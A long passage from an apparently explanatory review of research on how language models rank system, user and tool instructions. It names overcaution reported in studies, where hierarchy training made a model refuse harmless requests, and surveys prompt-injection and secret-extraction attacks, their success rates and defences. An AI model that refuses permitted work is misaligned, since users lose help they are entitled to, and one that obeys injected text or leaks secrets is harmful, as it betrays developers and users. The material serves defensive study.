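|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Separating the roles lowered every model's average score, by 13.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and only slightly for the others. More than half of Llama's drop came from one tool task, where its score fell from 89.0 to 20.3 when the material arrived as tool output instead of in the user's message. The problem seems to be with the tool format rather than with role separation in general.

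The averages also don't show that separating roles can help a model keep a secret but make it worse at following format rules. With separate roles, Claude 3 Sonnet's scores on both password tasks rose from about 86% to about 97%, even when nobody attacked it. It did worse on the tasks with format rules.

The fall in the last column is much larger, but it can't be attributed to the roles alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same conflict inside one user message, so their figures show how badly models handled conflict between roles, but not whether the models would have handled it better without separate roles. The 2026 experiment makes this comparison with its shared-message arrangement, at least for instructions about format and style.

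In one case, putting material in a single message clearly helped. Mu and colleagues tried to distract models from their system message by adding 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task. Examples written as separate user and assistant turns were generally more distracting than the same kind of examples in one user message. In the model they studied most closely, adding more examples increased the distraction with separate turns but not with a single message. The assistant turns look like the model's own earlier responses, which may make them harder to ignore than a list of examples from the user.

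### How often the system message lost in 2025

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on simple conflicts over language, capital letters, length and keywords. The system message contained the developer's constraint, and the user message contained the opposite one. Given only one constraint, the models followed it in 75% to 91% of replies. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message's constraint ranged from an average of 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini.

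Part of the explanation is that models have preferences of their own. To find them, the researchers put both constraints in one user message, gave neither priority, and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that satisfy each constraint. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means that the same constraint always wins. Many scores were beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other, which means that the favoured constraint won at least three times as often as its rival. All six models preferred lower case to capitals and long answers to answers of fewer than five sentences. A developer whose rule happens to match such a preference could conclude that the system message works well, when the model would have behaved the same way without it.

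The same researchers added a sentence telling the model which constraint to put first, and varied whether it appeared in the system message or the user message. Without other changes, its position made little difference. When they also labelled the constraints with typed names such as "Constraint 1", obedience rose to between 37% and 77% with the priority sentence in the system message, and to between 52% and 81% with it in the user message. All six models did better with the sentence in the user message. For these models, a clear explanation in ordinary words affected obedience more than the role it came from.

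Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea, putting a general statement of the ranking at the start of the system message, but the models they tested hardly improved. The two results are compatible, since a sentence that names the two conflicting constraints leaves the model much less to work out than a general principle about roles does.

### IH-Benchmark and more recent models

The broadest recent test is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security firm HiddenLayer. It evaluated 32 model configurations, 19 closed and 13 with open weights, and ran each of its 2,688 tests five times. Of these tests, 2,323 contain a conflict. The other 365 are ordinary requests, which the models handled correctly at least 96% of the time on average.

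The conflicts come in two kinds. In system-over-user tests, the user asks for something the system message forbids, such as a refund after six weeks in the lamp shop example. In user-over-tool tests, the user asks for something harmless, but the tool output contains an instruction that nobody authorised, as a doctored warranty page might. Some of the tool tests use simulated assistants for coding, retail and health support, in which the model decides which tools to call.

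On average, models upheld the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of system-over-user tests and 69.6% of user-over-tool tests. Overall scores ranged from 97.8% for GPT-5.4 to 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B, which followed the user's instruction in only 5.4% of the user-over-tool tests. Open-weight models trailed closed models by more on tool output (55.5% against 79.3%) than on system messages (78.6% against 88.7%).

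Models that scored well on one kind of conflict usually scored well on the other, but there were exceptions. Grok 4.20 obeyed the system message in 92.7% of tests but resisted tool output in only 61.2%. A developer who tested it only with users who contradict the system message would get a misleading impression of how it handles web pages.

The results also depend on what the higher-ranked instruction protects.

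| What the model should uphold | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Permitted targets and details of a tool call | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Accurate and complete information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Language, wording and layout | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Limits on which tools to use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
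| The user's own task | Not tested | 66.6% |

Models were fairly good at refusing when a tool's output prompted them to leak data or take unauthorised actions. They were much worse at keeping their answer in the right language or leaving out an added disclaimer. The gap between the two kinds of conflict shrinks from 15 points to about 7 when the comparison excludes format and covers only the four other requirements that appear in both columns.

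Whether some of the format failures count as failures depends on how a conflict is defined. Suppose a user asks for a summary, and a tool's output contains an instruction to add a disclaimer at the end. The user hasn't forbidden the disclaimer, so a model that added it would be following Guo and colleagues' formal rule but breaking OpenAI's stricter Model Spec. McCauley and colleagues count it as a failure, which seems right for an application that reads pages from strangers.

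The low score for limits on tools in the system-over-user column comes mainly from system messages that banned every tool. Models complied with those bans 53% of the time, compared with 90% when the system message banned one particular tool.

Stronger wording helped on average. Compliance with a restriction rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Detailed warnings about untrusted tool output raised resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but their effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the time without a warning. With the detailed warning, Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

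In the strictest version of the system-over-user tests, the system message also specified the exact refusal to give. The average fell back to 85.0%, but this doesn't show that models broke the restriction more often, because a reply now had to both respect the restriction and contain the refusal.

Several checks support the benchmark's figures. A language model judged some of the replies, and its pass or fail decisions matched the researchers' own on all 300 replies they labelled. In a sample of 10,000 replies that had resisted tool output, 96% also completed most or all of the user's task, so models weren't passing just by refusing to work. However, the tests use only one user turn and a fixed list of attacks, which tends to make a model look more secure than it is.

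IH-Benchmark measures how well models respect roles, but it never puts the same conflict in a single message, so it does not show how much of that ability they would lose in a concatenated prompt. The difference between 84.6% and 69.6% also does not measure the effect of moving text from one role to another, because the two kinds of test use different instructions.

### The same text from a tool and from a user

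Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, tested identical text in tool results and user turns. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, he described tests of 42 models with a weather assistant. In one test, the text was an instruction to ignore the question and reply with a meaningless code. Claude Opus 5 followed it in none of six attempts when it appeared in a tool result, and in all six when it appeared in a user turn.

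With only the role changed, Opus 5 ignored the text when it came from a weather service and obeyed it when it came from the user. Both responses were correct, since users may change their minds but a weather service has no authority to give orders. In this small example, the role label let the model distinguish between the two.

Six attempts in each role are enough to suggest that the role mattered. If six of the twelve replies would have complied regardless of role, the chance that all six would be replies to the instruction in the user role is 1 in 924. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because Fisher chose Opus 5 as his most striking case. If he made the same comparison for all 42 models, the chance of at least one such split by luck would be about 1 in 22.

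Opus 5 had no failures in six attempts, but six attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate. A model that obeyed the tool result 39% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through six attempts without a failure. Opus 5 also complied more often with other versions of the text in the tool result, so the zero failures apply to one plain wording and aren't a general measure of the model's security.

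Fisher points out that a meaningless code is an obvious sign of a test, which is another weakness of many experiments of this kind. One Qwen model's visible reasoning identified the injected text as an attack in 62 of 86 trials. The model obeyed the text in 39 of those 62, sometimes after reasoning that the tester probably wanted it to. Obedience for that reason is little evidence of how the model treats tool output.

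### Which effects hold across models

Nearly all the models tested in these studies produce fewer replies that follow every rule as the number of rules grows. They also follow an otherwise easy instruction less often when another role contradicts it. In IH-Benchmark, tool output caused more failures than user messages did for all but five of the 32 configurations, although the tests for the two weren't identical.

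In a single experiment that used the same instructions for every model, the system role helped some models and hurt others. When instructions conflicted, it helped Gemma-4-31B and hurt Llama-3.1-8B. When they didn't conflict, it helped Gemini Flash and hurt Claude Haiku. Because these results come from one experiment, differences between research groups can't explain why they point in opposite directions.

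Model size doesn't reliably predict the effect either. Among the Gemma 4 models, the gain from using the system role grew with size, from zero to +0.19 and then +0.45. But Llama-3.3-70B, though larger than any of them, did better without the system role. In Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini followed the system message slightly more often than the full GPT-4o.

Training is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues link the relatively good results of OpenAI's models to the company's training on the instruction hierarchy. Training would also explain why Gemma 4 gains from a system role while Gemma 3, whose template has no such role, doesn't. None of these comparisons varied training alone, so they can only make the explanation plausible.

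The lamp shop can therefore sensibly put its refund rule in the system message if the model's developer trained it to respect that role, but it should still test the placement. It can do this with little effort by running a few hundred typical conversations with the rule in each place and counting how often the assistant follows it. It would need to repeat the test after switching models, because a placement that improved compliance in one model could reduce it in the next.

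### Whether system messages stay secret

Developers sometimes put information they want to hide from users in the system message, because text in this separate role never appears in the chat window. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested how well models protect such information. The study gave 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies, a system message containing a random 16-character code and strict instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal the code.

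The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, so it succeeded with 86% of the models that could be. Of the 296, 234 revealed the code in response to one of the techniques the researchers had prepared, before the agent began to look for its own.

The 50 models that kept the code secret include many recent ones from the leading companies, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. But newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. An older model based on Llama 3.1 was also among the 50.

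The agent's successes are stronger evidence than its failures. A model that printed the code followed a user's request over its system message at least once, and an exact-match check confirmed the output. When a model didn't print the code, the methods the agent tried had failed, but others might work. The code also had no meaning, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that a model might be less likely to reveal a password or a patient's record.

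How well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 protected information depended heavily on the opponent. In IH-Benchmark, both respected limits on disclosure in more than 95% of system-over-user tests. In the other study, both revealed the code to the attacking agent, although the two studies may have run the models with different settings.

The study put the code only in the system message, so it can't show whether a concatenated prompt would leak more. It does show that a separate role isn't a safe place for a secret. The researchers advise developers to keep secrets out of system messages. The lamp shop would lose nothing if a customer extracted its refund rule, which is presumably on its website. But it should keep a staff discount code or the password to its order database somewhere the model can't read it.

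## Training experiments that teach models to respect roles

A system role helps some models and hurts others. Researchers can check whether training explains the difference by training copies of one model on different examples, or with different role markings, and giving every copy the same test.

### The first instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues needed examples that would teach a model to rank instructions. A model that ignored its users would resist many attacks but be useless. The researchers wanted a car dealer's assistant to switch to Spanish if a customer asked, because that fits the dealer's purpose, but not to give gardening advice.

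"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes experiments that trained a model to follow instructions according to the rank of their source. To teach the model to combine instructions from several roles, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put them in messages with different roles. They then trained the model to answer the whole request. To teach it to resist lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they added such an instruction and trained the model to reply as it would have without it, or to refuse if no useful reply was possible. For web pages they used a blunter rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction in a search result.

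The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of training, such as attempts to extract a password from the system message. A system message that explained the ranking helped much less.

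The training also made the model somewhat overcautious. In two tests made up of harmless requests that touch on the system message or look like attacks, it refused or ignored more requests than the comparison model did. The researchers didn't expect ordinary users to notice this, but they expected powerful attacks to keep working. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

### How StruQ separates instructions from data

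A few months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had addressed a narrower problem. It covers applications with one instruction from the developer and one piece of untrusted data, where the model should never follow an instruction in the data. If the lamp shop used a model only to summarise warranty pages, that would be such an application.

In the first of StruQ's three parts, the application's software puts the instruction and the data into a fixed layout, with five reserved tokens to mark where each section begins. In the second, a filter deletes any text in the data that the tokenizer could turn into one of those tokens. The filter repeats until nothing is left to delete, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another.

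The third part is training. Chen and colleagues started from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because ordinary instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they inserted an unrelated instruction into the data of each example that had any, and in about half of these cases they also imitated the boundaries between parts of the prompt. The target reply always answered only the developer's instruction.

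The added instructions came from the same collection as the legitimate ones, so the model couldn't learn to recognise an attack by its topic or style. Only an instruction's position showed whether to follow it. A rival defence, BIPIA, used a separate set of attack instructions in training. One simple attack succeeded against it 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test data but 54% of the time on StruQ's. Chen and colleagues suspect that BIPIA's model had partly learned to ignore a certain kind of instruction wherever it appeared.

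The StruQ paper tested its defence on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with attacks that tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. Attacks written by hand succeeded up to 96% of the time without the defence and at most 2% with it. Automated attacks, refined through repeated trials, succeeded more often against the defence. It cut the success rate of one that uses a second language model from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. The strongest attack, which needs access to the model's internal calculations, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The defence hardly changed the quality of ordinary replies.

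### How SecAlign changes the training objective

StruQ trains the model towards the right reply and never shows it the wrong one. In training, the model minimises a number called the loss. For an input x that contains an attack, StruQ's loss is

loss = −log p(good reply | x)

The training loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that raising this probability isn't enough for a language model. When a model sorts emails into two categories, making one category more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model can write so many different texts that the good reply can become more probable while the reply the attacker wants becomes only slightly less so.

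SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of replies. Suppose the shop's model has to summarise a warranty page into which someone has planted a question about dinosaurs. The good reply is the summary, and the bad reply is an answer about dinosaurs. The loss, taken from a standard method called direct preference optimisation, compares the two:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

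Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the bracket affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.626.

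SecAlign takes each planted instruction from another training example and uses that example's correct answer as the bad reply, so nobody has to write bad replies by hand. In one measurement on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of bad replies to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the good replies less likely.

Chen and colleagues kept the existing template for models that already had chat training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they put the developer's instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, so SecAlign made an existing distinction between roles stricter. On this model, the strongest attack they tried succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 89%, 27% and 1%.

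### The re-evaluation of 2025

Both projects had mainly tested whether an attacker could get the model to print one particular phrase. For *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained Llama models and tested whether an attacker could get them to perform a range of tasks instead. One test set covers seven language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar, and the other consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The attack score measures how well the model completes the attacker's task, so it falls when the model tries the task but gets it wrong.

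| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, strongest attack | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Language tasks, handwritten attack | 52% | 3% | 6% |
| Language tasks, automated attack | 100% | 80% | 24% |
| Language tasks, automated attack adapted to the defence | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Exam questions, handwritten attack | 46% | 10% | 14% |
| Exam questions, automated attack | 100% | 88% | 72% |
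| Exam questions, automated attack adapted to the defence | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The defences still stopped most handwritten attacks. The automated attacks require many hours of computation and access to the model's weights, so they're a more realistic threat to open models than to hosted ones. Because they take so long, Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 examples from the language tasks and 25 from the exam questions. The 72% for SecAlign is therefore 18 successful attacks out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 86%, still far above the original 8%.

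The defences also reduced the model's performance more than their developers had reported. The original evaluations compared replies with those of an older OpenAI model, and a model can become noticeably worse and still beat a weak model about as often. Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models with the undefended Llama. The StruQ version won 21.6% of these comparisons and the SecAlign version 36.4%, whereas a model of equal quality would win about 50%. On the language tasks with no attack, the undefended model scored 65%, StruQ 54% and SecAlign 48%.

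The two studies differ even more in their results for GPT-4o mini, which has OpenAI's hierarchy training. When the SecAlign researchers put their instruction in the user message and the data in a tool message, a simple handwritten attack succeeded 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues used a stronger handwritten attack and measured attack scores of 68% and 75%. The model scored almost the same, 71% and 73%, on ordinary tasks from the same test sets, so it seems to have carried out the attacker's task nearly every time.

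The attacks differed, but the message format may also help explain the results. Jia and colleagues define a prompt as an instruction and its data joined together. If they also sent both parts to GPT-4o mini in a single user message, the parts had the same rank in the hierarchy, and the result would measure how the model handles a concatenated prompt.

### Shortcuts that look like respect for roles

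A model can resist attacks without using roles. In the usual training data, suspicious text appears only in low-ranked messages, so a model that learns to ignore suspicious text scores the same as one that learns to check the role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed tests to distinguish the two kinds of model.

The researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on examples modelled on the 2024 hierarchy data. The test assistants had rules. A financial assistant, for example, had to refuse to recommend specific investments. The researchers then added a sentence cancelling the rules, either to the user's message or to the developer's own system message. A model that respects roles should keep refusing if the sentence is in the user's message but may comply if it is in the system message, since developers can withdraw their own rules.

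Before the training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. Afterward, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the training had made it less sensitive to roles. The test has only 50 prompts, with ten replies to each, and a system message that states a rule and then cancels it is unusual. Still, it is hard to explain why the 26-point difference almost disappeared if the model had learned to check where the sentence came from.

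For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues excluded attacks from the training data and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. In one, the system message instructs the model to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question. The researchers then tested the model on real attacks collected from online games.

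On the two hardest test sets, the model's resistance to attacks rose from 4% to 33%. It still failed on some attacks that looked easy, so Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The replies hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions whichever message they appeared in. When the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, resistance on the two test sets rose to 96% and 72%. Ye and colleagues later reached a related conclusion, that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds.

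The improved model also did worse when the task was not at the start of the system message. Many developers begin with a general sentence, such as one telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. In one controlled test, putting a few such sentences before the task cut the model's success from 100% to below 50%, while putting them after the task did much less harm. To check that distance from the start of the prompt was responsible, the researchers inserted meaningless blank tokens instead, and in another test changed only the position numbers that the model uses to track word order. The model's resistance fell gradually in both cases. It had learned to treat the first few tokens as privileged and all later tokens as roughly equal.

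Adding training examples with such opening sentences reduced this weakness too, but Wang and colleagues expect any training set to leave other shortcuts. They propose making the real boundary easier to detect. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. In their method it gets

position = k + 1 + d

with d set to 256 or 512. Tokens within each message keep their usual order, so the model receives the same text with a large gap in the numbering between the roles.

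With the original 2,300 examples, the gap raised resistance on one of the hard test sets from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma-2-9B. On the other hard set, resistance rose only from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. Llama's resistance fell from 90% to 85% on an easier set. Adding swapped examples had raised Llama's resistance more than the gap did on both hard sets. The gap helped more against the second shortcut, where it outperformed ordinary training on every set of attacks, and it had little effect on normal replies. Giving the reserved tokens extra training hardly helped on the hard sets, which suggests that a few markers at the edges of a message are a weak signal.

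### Marking every token

A long warranty page might contain thousands of tokens, with reserved tokens marking its role only at the start and end. Several designs instead build the role into the model's representation of each token, so the signal is as strong in the middle of the page as at its edges.

Instructional Segment Embedding, proposed by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, does this by addition. To the list of numbers, or vector, that represents each token, it adds a second vector for the token's role:

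input = vector for the token + vector for its role

During training, the model learns four role vectors, one each for system text, user text, data and its own output. In a model such as Llama-3-8B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers, these vectors add about 16,000 parameters to the existing eight billion.

In tests, the role vectors raised average resistance to indirect prompt injection by about 16 percentage points when the training data contained no attacks. They also improved general instruction following by up to 4.1 points. One trained model complied with about 10% more harmless requests, while two others complied with slightly fewer. Wu and colleagues tested only models with 8 or 13 billion parameters in single-turn conversations, and they found little protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

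ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens and adds no trainable parameters. Zverev and colleagues compared it on six base models with Wu and colleagues' design, which adds learned role vectors. ASIDE also lowered attack success from 15.3% to 8.8% on a test with computer code and from 45.6% to 28.1% on attacks like those used for StruQ. The learned role vectors made practically no difference on these two tests and improved results on the others by only one or two points.

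This conflicts with the large gains that Wu and colleagues measured. A likely reason is that Zverev and colleagues gave their comparison model both reserved tokens and a written explanation of which part was data, which left less for the role vectors to add. If so, learned role vectors may mostly repeat information that a model can get from a clear explanation, while ASIDE's rotation adds more.

ASIDE had little effect on the quality of replies, except with Mistral-7B, which did worse on one measure and slightly better on another. Using ASIDE requires changing the model's code and retraining the model, so a shop that rents a hosted model can't use it. The application also has to identify which text is data. That is easy for a warranty page but harder for a customer's message, which may contain both a request and a pasted email. The experiments used only two categories, and a full hierarchy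 would need a different rotation for each extra role.

Researchers have also tested role embeddings on Llama 3 against attacks that grow stronger as the prompt includes more examples of bad behaviour. If p is the probability of a bad reply after n examples, these attacks roughly follow the rule

−log p = C × n^(−b)

so the left side shrinks, and the bad reply becomes more likely, as n grows. Ordinary training against such attacks raises C but leaves b unchanged. An attacker can make up for that with a longer prompt. If b were 0.5, for example, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples.

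The researchers added a "user" or "assistant" vector to every token at nearly every layer of the model, then trained it on about 2,000 conversations. This lowered b, so extra examples helped the attacker less. Adding the vectors only at the input had a weaker effect. Ordinary conversation didn't get worse, but the model learned less from harmless examples in a number-sequence task, which could matter to developers who put worked examples in their prompts. The results are preliminary, and the researchers suggest that adding the vectors from the start of chat training might avoid this side effect.

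### IH-Challenge

The IH-Challenge experiment applied hierarchy training to a much more capable model, GPT-5 Mini, without changing how it represents roles. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works badly if the grader makes mistakes or if the model can get a high score for the wrong reason. For example, a model could do well on many security tests by refusing every message that contains the word "password".

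Each task has three parts: a message from a high-ranked role, a blank for a message from a lower-ranked role, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The high-ranked message might require valid JSON, ban certain words or forbid the model to reveal a PIN. The researchers kept these rules simple so that failures would result from mishandling the conflict rather than from the difficulty of the task. The program checks only the high-ranked rule, so it works with any text in the blank.

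They avoided using a language model as the grader because such judges make mistakes even in easy cases. In one such case, the system message required a lower-case label, a developer message called for a capital letter, and the model correctly answered "positive", but the judge counted this as a successful attack.

The tasks fall into four groups. Tasks in the first group have one rule, and those in the second combine two to six. The third group requires the model to find information in a message and report it in a strict format. The fourth tests for excessive refusal, counting it as a failure if the model refuses harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

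A second language model, with its safeguards removed, writes a message to fill the blank. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, receives the grader's result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacker model doesn't learn, but its attacks become harder to resist during training because they have to work on GPT-5 Mini as it improves. The researchers mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve GPT-5 Mini's other abilities.

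Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model was already close to perfect on some of them, and the individual results varied a lot.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
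| CyberSecEval 2, an outside prompt injection test | 88% | 91% |
| People who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

The training brought no improvement in how the model handles conflicts between system and developer messages, although there was room for it. Guo and colleagues don't explain why. This matters when the shop's instructions contradict a rule that OpenAI sets for the shop's assistant. The shop's refund rule, which a customer might challenge, falls under the second row and benefits from the training.

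The perfect score on the internal prompt injection test is weaker evidence than it seems, because that test uses a fixed list of attacks. The results from human testers are a better guide. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models on the same types of task and offered a bounty, usually $510, to be split among those who succeeded. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4% after training. Testers partly made up for this by making more attempts, an average of 52 per task instead of 33, and they still beat the trained model on nearly 12% of tasks. Adding a monitor that checks each reply for violations reduced this to 7.1%.

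An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against the finished GPT-5 Mini had a low success rate at first. The rate then climbed steadily, though more slowly when the monitor was on. So the training makes successful attacks rarer and increases the time and computing power needed to find them, but someone with enough of both can still succeed.

The gains extended to rules that no Python program could grade. With a safety policy in its system message, the trained model gave unsafe replies to 0.7% of difficult requests, down from 6.6% before training. It stayed about as helpful, and its scores on science and mathematics questions didn't fall. Chat quality declined slightly, which could matter to a company whose customers mostly want pleasant conversation.

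Leaving harmless requests that look forbidden out of the training data made the model slightly more robust, at 95.7%, but much less useful. Its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% for the full training.

### What training adds to a format

IH-Challenge used the same role format before and after training, so it measures the effect of training, not of the format. Wu and colleagues varied both, training versions of Llama-2-13B with typed labels, reserved tokens or role vectors on data with or without examples of attacks. The table gives the average share of indirect prompt injections that each version resisted.

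| Role marking | No attacks in training, familiar tests | No attacks in training, new tests | Attacks in training, familiar tests | Attacks in training, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed labels | 50.8% | 47.1% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| Reserved tokens | 50.6% | 50.7% | 99.2% | 82.9% |
| Role vectors | 66.4% | 61.1% | 99.8% | 90.3% |

When the training data had no attack examples, replacing typed labels with reserved tokens made almost no difference to the model's resistance to attacks. Adding attack examples raised resistance by 32 to 49 points in both formats. A model with typed labels that was trained on attack examples did far better than one with reserved tokens that wasn't, so a developer can't judge a model's security from its template.

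Reserved tokens helped once the model had learned how to use them. Most of their advantage over typed labels was in resisting attacks that imitate the labels. The model with attack training resisted 70% of the familiar version of these attacks with typed labels and all of them with reserved tokens.

The StruQ experiments suggest that software can provide some of the same protection. When Chen and colleagues kept the filter and the attack training but went back to typed labels, the strongest imitation attack still succeeded only 1% of the time. Unlike reserved tokens, though, a filter requires its designers to anticipate imitations.

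They also tried defenses that need no training, against an attack that succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended Llama. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time when the prompt warned the model not to follow instructions in the data, and 85% of the time when the data was in quotation marks. Repeating the original task after the data reduced the success rate to 39%, while StruQ reduced it to zero. Newer models probably respond better to warnings, as the IH-Benchmark results suggest, but they have also had more training.

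The lamp shop can't train its provider's model, but it can use the roles the provider trained the model to respect. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put their task in the system message and other people's text in a separate message. If the shop puts everything in one user message, the model may still recognise an attack by its wording, but it can't apply its training about which roles take priority.

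## Measurements of how models represent roles internally

Replies alone don't show whether the shop's assistant ignored an instruction on the warranty page because of the page's role or because of the instruction's wording. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the page, usually with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

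After each of its layers, a model has a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers with a formula that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as Wh + b. To predict roles, the probe computes one score per role:

score(r) = wᵣ · h + bᵣ

Here h is the list of activations for one token, wᵣ is an equally long list of weights for role r, and bᵣ is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the correct role usually gets the highest score. A second formula turns the scores into probabilities:

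P(r) = e^score(r) / (sum of e^score over all roles)

If the only choices are user and tool, and their scores are 2 and 0, the probability of the user role is about 88%.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, so it can do little processing of its own. When it succeeds, the activations must already contain the information in a simple form. Its success doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

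A probe's training data matter as much as its formula, because the user text in ordinary conversations tends to consist of questions and requests, and a probe trained on it might only learn to detect questions. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapping each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. They excluded the markers' own activations and controlled for how far into the prompt each passage began.

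### Text that sounds like another role

They then applied the probes to real conversations, starting with a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The probes gave the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role. The average was still 83% when the researchers deleted every role marker, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. In that last case, the probes gave the reasoning only 2% for the user role.

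The probe had learned only how role markers change the activations for web text. Writing that sounded like reasoning must therefore have shifted the activations in the same direction as reasoning markers do, and by more than the user markers shifted them back. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

To check other models and roles, the researchers wrapped 200 conversations containing real people's messages in tool markers, as if the conversations had come from a web page. They call the probability of the user role "Userness". The table shows the average probabilities for the text that users wrote.

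| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Probability of tool role, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool markers lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. If markers decided the matter, it would have fallen to nearly zero.

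This was an extreme case, because everything inside the tool markers read like a chat. In 100 simulated attacks on an agent, each with a command inside an ordinary web page, the command still averaged 51% for the user role and only 33% for the tool role, even though all of the text came from a tool.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representations, but their measurements don't fully support this. A probe measures only one direction per role, so the true label could still affect other parts of the activations. The model can also attend to the role markers when it writes its reply.

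### Role readings and successful attacks

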